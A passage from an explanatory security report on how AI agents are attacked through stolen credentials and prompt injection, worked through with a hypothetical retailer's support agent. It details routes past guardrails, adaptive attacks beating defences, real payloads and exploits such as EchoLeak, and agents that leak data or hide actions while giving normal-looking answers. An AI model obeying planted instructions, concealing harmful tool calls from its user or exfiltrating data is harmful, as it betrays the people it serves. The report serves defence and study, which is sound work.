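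A short lifetime makes a token useless to anyone who finds or buys it later. Okta examined infostealer data released on 2 August 2026, which contained 44,791 tokens in one common format, not all of them for logging in, and others in a related encrypted format. On the release date, 1,843 tokens across the two formats had not expired, at most about 4% of the total. But the people who ran the malware had the tokens earlier, when more of them would still have worked.

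Short token lifetimes do less to limit a thief who acts at once than one who waits. A one-hour token stolen at a random moment has 30 minutes left on average. At the rate of Jet Night's supplier, 30 minutes of use would cost the victim about $60,000. An agent that works for longer than an hour also needs a way to get new tokens, and a thief who steals the credential used for renewal can keep getting them too.

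Narrow scope limits what a thief can do with the token. If the leaked key in the FortiGuard case had allowed only requests to one model, the attacker could not have created a user or subscribed to anything, although he could still have run up charges on that model. The retailer could restrict its payment token to refunds on the original card, which would stop a thief from sending himself store credit but would also stop the support agent from offering it to customers who want it. The token must still allow everything the agent's work requires, so a thief who steals it can do at least that much.

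A token restricted to its recipient is accepted by only one service. This restriction is especially important with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools and data, because MCP puts another server between the agent and the system it uses. Suppose the retailer's agent reaches the order database through an MCP server. If that server accepted any valid token from the retailer's login system, an attacker could use a token stolen from the staff holiday calendar to open the order records. The server should therefore check that each token was meant for it.

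The MCP server should also have its own token for the database instead of passing on the agent's. Otherwise the database has to accept tokens meant for a different service, and no one can tell from its logs whether a request came from the agent or the server. According to AppSec Adventures' summary, Kaspersky recommends separate tokens for MCP and model components. Some companies leave AI systems online without any password, and Hackread's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* reports that attackers look for these systems.

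A service can also bind a token to one client, the program that is supposed to present it. The client signs each request with a private key, and the service checks the signature against a fingerprint of the key in the token. A thief who copies only the token can't produce the signature. The protection fails if he can also copy the private key, so it works best when the key is stored in hardware it can't be copied from. Binding might not have helped much at Drift if the vendor had kept both the tokens and the signing keys where the attackers could reach them.

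### Keeping the secret away from the agent

The retailer's application already keeps its tokens out of the model's context. A credential broker also keeps them off the machine where the agent runs. To issue a refund, the agent sends the broker a request without a payment token. The broker checks the request against its rules, adds the token and passes the request to the payment service. An infostealer on the agent's machine therefore has no payment token to copy.

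A broker also keeps secrets away from the agent, so the agent cannot reveal them in conversation. This would have helped METR, an AI research organisation that lost about $600,000 in model credits after an attacker got an exposed agent to disclose its provider key.

But an AI gateway is a broker for provider keys, so a company that adopts a broker concentrates risk in the same way that makes gateways attractive to attackers. The risk is smaller if the broker can't be reached from the internet and requests a short-lived token for each task instead of storing permanent ones. An attacker who copies that broker's storage gets little of lasting value, but one who controls the running broker can still request new tokens. The company therefore has to protect the broker at least as well as the systems behind it.

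### Separating the agent from its user

Companies often reuse one machine identity for several programs because it saves work. If the retailer's support agent shares its database token with a program that writes sales reports, a thief who breaks into the reporting program can read customers' contact details. The database logs will record his queries under the same identity as the agent's, and staff can't cancel the token without stopping both programs. Giving each program its own identity avoids these problems, but it doesn't reduce what a thief can do with the identity he has stolen.

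Giving the agent its own identity leaves open the question of whose authority it is using. With delegated authority, the token names both the user and the agent, and the service checks the rights of each. In the permission graph *R* of Siu and colleagues, a request from user *u* through agent *a* for resource *r* succeeds only if

(*u*, *r*) ∈ *R* and (*a*, *r*) ∈ *R*

Delegation therefore removes this form of the confused deputy problem. In the salary example, the HR database would reject the employee's request regardless of the model's output.

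A token that names both the user and the agent helps less with the retailer's mail. Customers have no accounts in the support system, so the only user the token could name is the employee who told the agent to work through the inbox, and that employee may see every order. If a stranger's email contains hidden instructions, the agent would follow them with a token that correctly names the employee and the agent. To limit that, the retailer's code would have to tie each email to one customer's orders before the agent acts, using better evidence than the sender's address, which a stranger can forge.

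### Capping the bill

A spending cap limits the cost of a stolen provider key, though it doesn't prevent the theft. Jet Night's supplier ran up charges of roughly $2,000 a minute. A daily cap of $10,000 would have stopped him after about five minutes if it blocked further requests. Some controls only send an alert, and then the loss depends on how soon someone reads it.

The cap also has to be one that the thief can't raise or evade. The intruder in Mandiant's Google Cloud case used the victim's account to request a higher processor allowance. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* describes another attacker who got around rate limits by continually creating and deleting machine identities. A limit on each identity would not stop this attacker, so the cap should cover the whole account, and only a separate administrator should be able to raise it.

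A cap can also disrupt the retailer's own service, because its support agent stops working once the thief has used up the day's allowance. The retailer can reduce this problem by giving each application its own budget within the overall cap.

### Acting through a live session

All these controls work best when a thief copies a credential and uses it elsewhere. Suppose instead that malware on a support employee's laptop operates the browser in which she is already logged in. The attacker copies nothing. He types instructions to the agent through her session and approves the large refunds himself. The retailer could have every control in place, and his requests would still pass:

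| Control | Why the attacker's request passes |
|---|---|
| Short-lived tokens | The browser renews the session as it does for the employee |
| Narrow scope | Refunds and approvals are part of her job |
| Restriction to one recipient | The request goes to the retailer's own console |
| Binding to one client | The request comes from her browser, which can sign it |
| Credential broker | The broker adds the payment token to what looks like an ordinary refund |
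| Separate machine identities | The agent is using its own identity |
| Delegated authority | The token correctly names the employee and the agent |
| Spending cap | A few model calls are enough |

Some of the controls still limit the damage. Narrowly scoped credentials keep the attacker out of systems that the employee and the agent don't use, and a short session forces him to finish before she has to log in again. If the payment service required approval from a second employee, the attacker would also need that person's identity. That requirement is a payment rule, though, and would help even if he had stolen no credentials.

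A stronger login, such as one that requires a one-time code, also proves only that the employee was present when the session began, not that she wrote a later instruction. A company can't rely on login monitoring to find such misuse either. In the ShinyHunters thefts, the attackers used sessions that Salesforce had reason to accept.

A stranger who emails hidden instructions to the support address can also act through a live session, because the agent is already connected to the mailbox, the order database and the payment service. If the instructions influence the model, the attacker can use its access without stealing a credential.

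## Influence over a model beyond its guardrails

A stranger who emails a retailer's support address may get its AI agent to do something the system prompt forbids, even without an account, by planting instructions in content the model reads. Other attackers pose as a user the model trusts, change the agent's configuration, or send the request to a less guarded model. All four routes can lead to the same forbidden result, but only some require a stolen identity.

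### Four routes and the identities they need

Developers train models to give text more or less authority depending on its source. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, summarise the ranking from several vendors' documents. The model's safety training ranks highest, followed by the provider's system prompt (full authority), the application developer's prompt (high) and the user's message (medium). Web pages, retrieved documents and tool outputs have no authority, so the model should use the information in them but not follow their instructions.

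An attacker who poses as a trusted user moves his text from the bottom of this ranking to the middle. At the retailer, he needs a stolen session to do that because only employees can type into the console, but on a public chatbot he needs no stolen identity because anyone can be the user.

An attacker can plant instructions without a stolen identity wherever strangers can write to something the agent reads, such as a mailbox or a product review, but a stolen identity makes it easier. Someone with an employee's account can edit internal documents that outsiders can't reach, and someone with a supplier's mailbox can write from an address the retailer's staff already know. The planted text still has no authority in the vendors' ranking, but it appears where employees don't expect an attack and the filter isn't set up to look for one.

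An attacker usually does need a stolen identity with high privileges to change the configuration. The retailer's administrator can edit the system prompt, so a thief with that account can delete the rule that an order record must support a refund. The agent then grants improper refunds while following its instructions. The thief could also switch off the filter on incoming mail without changing the model. Safety training is meant to hold even against a malicious system prompt, but it doesn't always. Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts than Sonnet 4.6, although the newer model improved on most other measures of alignment.

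Unlike other configuration changes, adding text to an agent's memory does not always require an account. If the agent saves notes from what it reads, a stranger can add text to its memory by sending an email. Vendors give these automatically saved notes no authority, but the agent reads them again in later sessions.

The last route is to use a model that refuses less. An attacker who only wants text, such as a fake bank notice, can download such a model and run it himself without a stolen identity. But that model has no access to the retailer's tools. To get a refund, he has to make the retailer's own application use it, which normally means changing the application's settings as an administrator.

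The choice of model can greatly affect an attack's chance of success. In tests that Anthropic published in July 2026, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 20.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's model, and 43.9% against Luna, another version. Some systems also switch models automatically. Anthropic describes safety classifiers that switch a conversation from Claude Opus 5 to the older Opus 4.8, which is less resistant to planted instructions. Anthropic judges the combination safer overall because the older model is less capable.

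### Why models follow planted instructions

SQL injection is the database attack described earlier, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Its remedy is a parameterised query, a command with an empty slot for the typed text. The database treats whatever fills the slot as a value, even if it looks like a command.

A language model has no such slot. The retailer's application can put markers around a customer's email and tell the model that everything between them is data, but the markers and the explanation are only more text in the model's input. David C recommends some measures of this kind because they make attacks harder, but they do not provide the guarantee that a parameterised query does.

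Attackers can exploit the same weakness by imitating the markers. Damianakis and Psounis call this structural spoofing, in which injected text copies the format of a channel with more authority, such as the system prompt. Ranking channels by authority works only to the extent that the model can tell them apart.

David C suggests viewing the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Checking both the user's and the agent's rights fixes an ordinary confused deputy, as in the salary example, but the model itself can't reliably tell whose wishes it is carrying out. David C therefore advises companies to reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and not to use a language model where they can't tolerate the remaining risk.

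This is why David C considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. A team that expects a complete fix may connect its agent to sensitive systems and rely on a product that claims to stop prompt injection. SQL injection became known in the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and safer defaults made it rare only after years of breaches. He fears a similar wave of breaches, and this time there may be no complete fix.

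### Harmful steps that look routine

An attacker doesn't need to jailbreak an agent if the harmful step resembles the agent's normal work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition built around such steps. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and a planted instruction tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. In another, a coding agent asked to fix a bug adds a backdoor to the program instead. These agents routinely mark email as read and edit code, so safety training gives them little reason to refuse.

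The organisers also required most attacks to be invisible in the agent's final answer. The user with the contract deadline would see a normal summary of the inbox. A log of the agent's tool calls would show what happened, but Dziemian and colleagues point out that such logs are too long and complex for most users to check.

Filters have the same difficulty as the model. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found that many of the texts that got past detectors read like ordinary office notices, such as a company policy that requires deleting a file when an appointment changes. A detector strict enough to catch such a notice would also block many genuine ones. Other successful texts presented the harmful action as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Reminding the model of the task doesn't help in those cases, because the harmful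 action appears to be part of it.

At the retailer, an ordinary-looking email might report a lost parcel, give a real order number and ask for store credit at a new address. The refund is improper only because the sender isn't the customer, and no one can tell that from the email's wording.

Training makes a model refuse most openly harmful requests, but not all. Anthropic gave Opus 5, working as a coding agent, 61 requests that break its usage policy, such as requests for help with malware, and ran each ten times. The model refused 89% of the time. In 112 harmful tasks on a simulated computer, it refused 93.75% of the time. Neither test included the extra safeguards that Anthropic may add in its products. Those safeguards matter most against an attacker who holds a user's session, because he can send the model harmful requests directly.

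### Training and filters against an attacker who adapts

In adversarial training, developers add attacks they have collected to the training data, along with the correct responses, which teaches the model to ignore similar attacks. Both this training and the filters that run outside the model often look excellent when researchers test them on a fixed set of known attacks.

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions, tested how well 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection hold up when the attacker adapts to them. For each defence, they chose an automated method that repeatedly revises an attack based on the target's response. They also held a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although the majority had failure rates near zero in their original evaluations.

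One model with adversarial training let through 2% of a standard set of attacks but 96% of the adapted ones. For two defences that emphasise the user's real task or mark out trusted text, the share of attacks let through rose from as low as 1% to above 95%. Of four separate detectors, three failed more than 90% of the time and the fourth failed 71% of the time.

The trained models were vulnerable to the new attacks because they had learned from a fixed set that did not include them. Nasr and colleagues note that image-recognition researchers met the same problem years ago. Training made image-recognition models meaningfully robust only when developers generated fresh attacks against the model as it learned, and then only against the kinds of attack they generated.

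These experiments show that a low failure rate on known attacks is poor evidence that a defence will stop a determined opponent. An ordinary criminal might not beat such defences nine times out of ten, because the attacker in the experiments had plenty of computing power and, in the detector tests, also saw the detector's confidence score, which a stranger writing to the retailer would not see. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

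### How well guardrails held in 2026

A system card reports the tests a developer ran on a model. The table compares results from Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 with those from the competition by Dziemian and colleagues, which used models from 2025. All Opus 5 figures are with extended thinking, where the model reasons at length before acting. Probes are classifiers that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Auto mode adds a second classifier, which blocks dangerous tool calls.

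| Model and setting | Attempts | Did the attacker adapt? | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models in the competition: tool use, coding and computer use | 271,588 in total | Yes, people revised their attacks after seeing responses | From 0.5% of attempts (Claude Opus 4.5) to 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
| Opus 5, same three settings, no added safeguards | 1 or 15 | No, a fixed set of 1,130 attacks | 0.2% with one attempt, 2.0% within 15 |
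| GPT-5.6 Sol, same test, through OpenAI's public service | 1 or 15 | No, the same fixed set | 3.1% with one attempt, 20.0% within 15 |
| Opus 5, coding | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | Partly, on earlier models in the same scenarios | 0.56% of attempts, 13 scenarios. With probes: 0.18%, 4 scenarios |
| Opus 5, operating a computer through its screen | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | Yes, on the test scenarios themselves | 0.54% of attempts, 1 scenario. With probes: 0.25%, 1 scenario |
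| Opus 5, web browsing | 10 in each of 129 scenarios | Anthropic calls the test adaptive; professional testers supplied the attacks | 3.70% of attempts, 11 scenarios. With auto mode: none |

The Opus line improved quickly. Under the same conditions, without added safeguards, Opus 4.8 had failed in 7.03% of coding attempts and 31.5% of browsing attempts. But a good result in one setting doesn't guarantee a good result in another. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did slightly better than Opus 5 in coding, failing in 0.45% of attempts, but far worse in web browsing, failing in 29.7%. A retailer choosing a model to handle email should therefore look for results from email tests.

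Opus 5's 0.56% is the share of individual attempts that worked. Any attacker expects most attempts to fail, so the low figure doesn't show that the problem has almost gone. A closer comparison with the 96% that Nasr and colleagues reached is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked, which was 13 out of 40. That is still much lower than 96%, but the coding attacker had practised on older models, so one that practised on Opus 5 might succeed more often.

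Anthropic ran the Opus 5 tests on its own model, but it used outside attack tools and scenarios from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, and reported weaknesses as well as strengths. When it published the card, it was still setting up a programme to pay outsiders to attack Opus 5 directly.

The competition's percentages include many attempts that were only experiments, because participants often tried several versions before submitting one for judging. Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-turn attacks, because participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to cause. That claim seems too strong, since an attack that caused the harm but was visible in the final answer usually counted as a failure, and more skilled participants might have found more attacks that worked.

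The zero for web browsing drew the most attention, including from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Testing 129 scenarios without a failure is impressive but doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If 2% of all such scenarios were breakable, a random sample of 129 would contain none of them about 7% of the time. Anthropic argues that its two classifiers fail independently because one checks what comes in and the other what goes out. But a routine-looking instruction that leads to a routine-looking action could pass both, and Nasr and colleagues got past combined guardrails. The result also applies to Anthropic's own product, so a company that connects the same model to its own tools can't assume it has the same protection.

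### One attempt and many attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If every attempt had the same chance *p* of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts would be

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* cites an earlier Gray Swan test in which the success rate rose quickly with repeated attempts. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, but the rate was 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after a hundred. VentureBeat reports a similar pattern for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, when the model was operating a graphical interface. Without safeguards, one attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the same model withstood all 200 attempts.

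The real rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts. With *p* at 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred. The real rates are lower because some scenarios are much easier to break than others. Extra attempts soon break the easy ones and then achieve little against the rest. When scenarios have different chances *p*ᵢ, their average success rate is always at or below what the formula gives for the average chance.

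Opus 5's computer-use test is an extreme case. Only 0.54% of the 2,800 attempts succeeded, or about 15, and all of them came in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. A company can't tell from the average whether its own agent's situation is more like that scenario or the other 13.

Anthropic notes that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. Each failed email to the retailer, for example, leaves a copy in the mailbox. An attacker can avoid this by trying each of many targets only once. If 10,000 agents read a web page with a planted instruction and each has a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 20 will obey, and none of their owners will see more than one attempt.

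### The argument that no finite set of guardrails is enough

Developers can keep lowering these rates, but a theoretical argument suggests they will never reach zero. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), a senior scientist at NIST, adapts a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel to AI guardrails. The peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the paper in May 2026.

The argument has three premises:

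- Guardrails are computations. Vassilev represents them as a checker *C*(*T*, *p*), a program that returns 1 only if a statement *T* is true and *p* is a proof of it that the program can verify.
- An organisation has a policy Π that blocks some prompts. The set of blocked prompts is Γ.
- Prompts can have any length. Γ is then infinite, because adding a harmless sentence to a blocked prompt produces a longer prompt that is still adversarial.

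From these Vassilev derives that, for any checker, there is a true statement *T* about a prompt in Γ such that

*C*(*T*, *p*) ≠ 1 for every *p*

In other words, the statement is true but the checker can never confirm it.

The proof uses Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's theorem. It concerns the statement "every program that outputs the prompt *x* is longer than *n*", where *n* is a large number. Only finitely many programs have length *n* or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, the statement must be true for infinitely many prompts. A program could search through all the prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker confirms the statement for some *x*, and then output that *x*. This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number *n*, which takes only about log₂ *n* bits to write, so it is much shorter than *n*. If it finished, it would output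 a prompt that only programs longer than *n* can output. It therefore never finishes, so the checker never confirms the statement for any prompt.

Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. NIST announced the result in June 2026 as a proof that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust against adversarial prompts.

The proof as written doesn't establish that conclusion. The statement it shows to be unprovable is about the length of the programs that can output a prompt, and a filter can block the prompt without computing that length. The proof also searches only Γ, which the paper defines as the prompts the policy already blocks. Finally, it doesn't use the requirement that guardrails let legitimate requests through. Any proof that guardrails must fail needs that requirement, because without it a finite filter could stop all attacks by rejecting every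 prompt.

The paper adds a theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, but its proof uses the same kind of statement. Vassilev's practical observations are more convincing. The maximum length is so large that no one could test every permitted prompt. Language is also ambiguous, as in his example of a request to show how people break the encryption that banks use. A historian, a student and a thief could all send that request in the same words. Even without Gödel's results, a guardrail that receives only those words must either refuse the historian or help the thief.

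Even if one accepts the conclusion, defenders can still do a lot. The proof shows that an evasive prompt exists, but it doesn't give an attacker a method for finding one or show how long the search would take. Vassilev expects that adding rules against newly discovered prompts will make attacks harder, because prompts that worked against the old policy may fail against the new one. NIST recommends that defenders keep their own testers constantly searching for such prompts, make continuous updates, and prepare to limit damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make finding a successful prompt take more resources than attackers have. The proof also doesn't affect limits that don't depend on wording, such as the payment service's $200 threshold.

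### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

In April 2026 the security company Forcepoint described ten instructions it had found planted on public web pages. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, some were fairly harmless. One falsely stated that the copyright owner had forbidden AI systems to answer questions about the page, and another told AI systems to credit a particular person and recommend his consulting services.

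Others were plainly malicious. One was meant to make coding agents delete files and directories. Another was meant to obtain a secret API key, which an attacker could then use in a further attack. A third, aimed at agents with access to a user's payment account, contained a payment link, an amount of $5,000 and full instructions for completing the transfer. Forcepoint researcher Mayur Sewani concludes from these specifics that its author intended to use it immediately, not just test it.

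That is good evidence of intent, but Infosecurity Magazine does not name any agent that obeyed one of the ten or anyone who lost money. For the payment to succeed, an agent would have to visit the page, be able to pay without asking its user, and follow the instruction. Many such payloads open with a stock phrase telling the model to ignore its previous instructions. Developers have known these phrases for years, so attacks that use them are probably weaker than the ones in the competitions.

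Planted instructions seem rare but increasing. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found more than 12,000 planted instructions, or about one per 100,000 addresses. They also cite Google's measurement of a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026. Both figures cover only what attackers published, but the harm also depends on how many agents visit those pages, which could be thousands for a popular site.

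Firmer evidence shows that the method can work against products in ordinary use. Damianakis and Psounis list working exploits that vendors have confirmed, including one that took data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything and one that ran an attacker's code through GitHub Copilot. A confirmed exploit proves that the product was vulnerable, but not that criminals used the weakness before the vendor fixed it.

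Most attempts fail, even in tests. Damianakis and Psounis collected data from two public competitions, in which only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their goal. Successes in real use are harder to count because the victim may not notice them. If instructions on a web page cause an agent to make a payment, and the agent then gives its user a normal summary of the page, the user may find the loss only on a bank statement, with nothing to connect it to the page.

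## Tool misuse, persistence and spread

Once a planted instruction has influenced an agent, the damage depends on the agent's tools, which it is usually authorized to use. Software could be tricked into misusing its legitimate permissions long before language models existed.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about how people used the programming language, and Tymshare's staff let it write to any file in its own directory so it could save them. That directory also held the company's billing records. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission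 to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy traces the loss to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and its licence to write in its directory. The compiler should have used only the customer's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to tell the operating system which authority it was using. Requiring both the customer and the compiler to have access to a file would have protected the bills. It would also have stopped the compiler from saving its statistics, because customers were not supposed to be able to change the file that held them.

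Hardy's remedy is the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one capability for the statistics file and receive another from the customer for the debugging output. A customer without access to the billing file could not give the compiler a capability for it.

The retailer's agent also combines two authorities, its own and that of the employee who instructs it. Tymshare's compiler had separate code for statistics and debugging, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. But an agent's model processes all its input together and, as Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) note in *Silent Egress*, can't reliably separate its user's request from a web page's instructions. Capabilities therefore help only if code outside the model decides which ones the agent gets for each task.

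### Permitted calls in a harmful order

A stranger sends a retailer's AI agent a complaint containing hidden text that asks for recent orders. The agent reads the complaint, queries the order database, and replies with a list of names and addresses. The retailer's systems permit all three calls, and the agent makes the same calls in the same order for an honest customer. The harm comes from other people's data moving from the database query into the reply, and none of the retailer's permissions covers that movement.

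Refunds have a similar gap, because the $200 approval limit applies to each refund separately. Ten refunds of $180 cost the retailer $1,800 and need no approval.

AgentWiki describes a comparable case involving the database service Supabase. The agent had a key to a private database, read tickets written by customers, and could write back into them. AgentWiki quotes an analysis that found that "no database permissions were violated".

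### Three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, gives developers a simple test for this danger. An attacker can steal data through an agent that combines three things:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker can get in front of the model
- a way to communicate externally.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook. Sending email obviously meets it, but so does loading an image from the web or showing the user a link, because the URL of either can contain the stolen data. The retailer's agent meets the first two conditions as soon as it opens the mailbox, and its reply tool meets the third.

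The test covers only theft by an outsider, as the table shows for an agent like the retailer's.

| Harm | Untrusted content | Private data | Way to communicate out | What else it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending customers' addresses to a stranger | Needed | Needed | Needed | Nothing |
| Improper store credit | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | A refund tool |
| Deleted records | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | A tool that can delete |
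| Fake login link sent to staff | Needed | Not needed | Needed | Staff who trust the sender |
| Large model bill | Needed | Not needed | Not needed | An agent that the text can keep busy |
| Data theft through an employee's stolen session | Not needed | Needed | Not needed | The session |

The last row matters most for campaigns that begin with a stolen identity. A thief who types into the console doesn't have to plant anything and sees the answer on screen. Removing the agent's reply tool would stop the stranger from getting the addresses by email, but the thief could still read them in the console.

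In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledged that his conditions cover only data theft, and welcomed Meta's extension of them. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) keeps untrusted input as one property, but widens private data to include sensitive systems and communication to include changing state, such as deleting a file or making a payment. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should have at most two of the three properties in a session.

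Willison then objected that Meta's diagram showed the combination of untrusted input and the power to change state as safe, even though that pair can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that an agent without the second property can't change any system that matters, and Meta relabelled the pair "lower risk". His reply answers the objection, but it means that a single tool can supply two of the three properties. A refund tool, for example, both gives access to a sensitive system and changes its state. A developer who counts tools instead of properties would miss that an agent with this tool already breaks the rule if it reads strangers' email.

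### EchoLeak from the inbox to the attacker's server

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how data can leave through a feature that few people would list as a tool. Aim Labs, the research group at the security company Aim Security, found it in January 2025. Copilot is an assistant that can search an employee's mail and files. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's context.

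The attack began with an email to an employee, which sat in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the steps that followed.

| Point on the path | Safeguard | How the attack got past it |
|---|---|---|
| The email arrives | A classifier that looks for prompt injection | The text read like an office request to a human colleague |
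| Copilot retrieves it | No firm separation between outside mail and internal files | Both entered the same context |
| Copilot writes sensitive details into a web address in its answer | A filter that removes outside links | The filter recognised one way of writing links and missed another |
| The employee's screen loads the address as an image | A browser rule that allows only approved sites | An approved Microsoft Teams service fetched the address on the browser's behalf |

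The attacker could then read the data in their own server log. The email also instructed Copilot not to mention it, so the employee would have seen at most a broken image.

Aim Labs called the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or follow a link, though they did have to use Copilot. Copilot read only what the employee was entitled to read, and it had no tool for sending email. The data got out because the program that displayed Copilot's answer loaded images automatically. A company that checked only Copilot's tools would have concluded that Copilot couldn't send data out.

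Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, and Aim Labs published it in June. Microsoft said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5.

EchoLeak's advance over an earlier attack on Copilot was that the victim didn't have to click a link. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes the earlier attack, from February 2024, in which an email made Copilot collect data from the inbox and hide it in a link that the victim then had to click. Microsoft fixed that flaw in July 2024. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate EchoLeak's novelty when they call it the first known case in which prompt injection caused actual data theft from an AI product in use. Both attacks were demonstrations by researchers.

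Other researchers have since found similar gaps in lists of approved sites. Willison describes one in a Salesforce agent, whose list still contained a domain that the company had let expire. The researchers registered the domain and received customer data there.

A related demonstration called ShadowLeak targeted ChatGPT's Deep Research, a feature that browses the web and could also read a user's Gmail. The stolen data left from OpenAI's servers, so *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a company monitoring its employees' browsers and computers might see nothing. OpenAI fixed the flaw in August 2025.

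### Measuring leaks that the user can't see

Lan and colleagues at eBay measured how often an agent leaks data while giving its user a normal answer. They ran Qwen 2.5, a small open model with 7 billion parameters, in an agent that could make web requests. They placed a secret in the model's context and asked the agent to summarise a web page. The program automatically fetched the page, including its title and search-engine description, and added it to the context. The page contained planted instructions telling the agent to send the secret to a server the researchers controlled.

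The researchers planted the instructions in four places: the title, the description, the body and the link text. The agent reached the page either directly or through redirects, and the instructions asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each of the 16 combinations 30 times.

The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1%) and in none of the 120 runs with harmless pages. The final answer gave no sign of the leak in 95% of the successful attacks, so a filter that checks answers would have missed nearly all of them.

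Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable but harder to spot. The agent contacted the server in 238 of 240 runs when asked to send the secret whole, and in 185 of 240 when asked to send it in pieces. The share of runs in which the first request contained recognisable secret material fell from 96.7% to 26.3%. Lan and colleagues report a lower figure, 15.8%, for the first three requests together. This contradicts their definition, which counts anything found in the first request towards the first three.

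The 88.1% can't be used as an estimate for commercial products. The researchers describe their setup as favourable to the attacker, because the secret was in plain view and the system prompt contained little besides the format for tool calls. They also call their success rates a lower bound, because they used simple attacks. They suggest that more capable models may be more vulnerable because they follow instructions better, but the Opus line got better at resisting planted instructions in 2026. The finding about normal-looking answers probably applies more widely, because it depends on the tool call being separate from the answer.

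In a smaller test, two-thirds of attacks still succeeded when the system prompt included a warning, while a list of approved domains stopped them all. The attacker's domain was not on that list, so the test did not cover attacks like EchoLeak, which sent its data through an approved service.

### Five paths through an agent

EchoLeak and the *Silent Egress* experiment both went from outside content through a model to a leak. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, place this among five paths that they say cover most observed attacks on agents:

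1. A user's own prompt causes a harmful tool call.
2. Content the agent fetches causes one.
3. One tool prepares the ground for another.
4. Someone poisons a searchable document store, and a later question brings up the planted text.
5. One agent passes malicious instructions to others.

The third path is the hardest to recognise from individual tool calls. In one of the survey's examples, an agent uses a messaging tool to trick someone into giving up a credential, then uses that credential through a cloud tool. The attacker who made the retailer's agent email a fake login page did much the same, except that he used the credential himself.

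Dehghantanha and Homayoun also propose a measure of how far an attacker is from doing damage. They draw the application as a graph *G*, in which an arrow from one part to another means that the first can influence the second. With *U* as the set of untrusted inputs and Π as the set of privileged actions, the privilege-escalation distance is

PED = min dist_G(*u*, π), over all *u* in *U* and π in Π

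This is the number of arrows on the shortest route from any untrusted input to any privileged action. At the retailer, a stranger's email must pass the incoming filter and then the model to cause a small refund, so that route has three arrows. A large refund also needs an employee's approval, which adds a fourth. The measure helps find short routes, but it normally counts every arrow equally, so a filter that attackers nearly always get past adds as much distance as one that nearly always stops them.

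According to the survey, the evidence is stronger for some attack paths than for others. Peer-reviewed work supports most of the attacks on tools and retrieval, but research on defences against attacks that spread between agents is mostly in preprints.

### Tools that return credentials

The retailer keeps its agent's tokens out of the model's context, but a tool can still put credentials there. In Willison's example, an attacker sends an email telling an assistant to forward its user's password-reset messages and delete them from the inbox. Anyone can request a reset for someone else's account, and the website sends the link to the owner's mailbox, where an agent with access can read it.

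Suppose the retailer's account with a parcel carrier is registered to the support email address. An attacker requests a password reset on the carrier's website, then hides text in a complaint to make the agent send him the link. He can now log in to the account and redirect parcels, which none of the agent's four tools could do.

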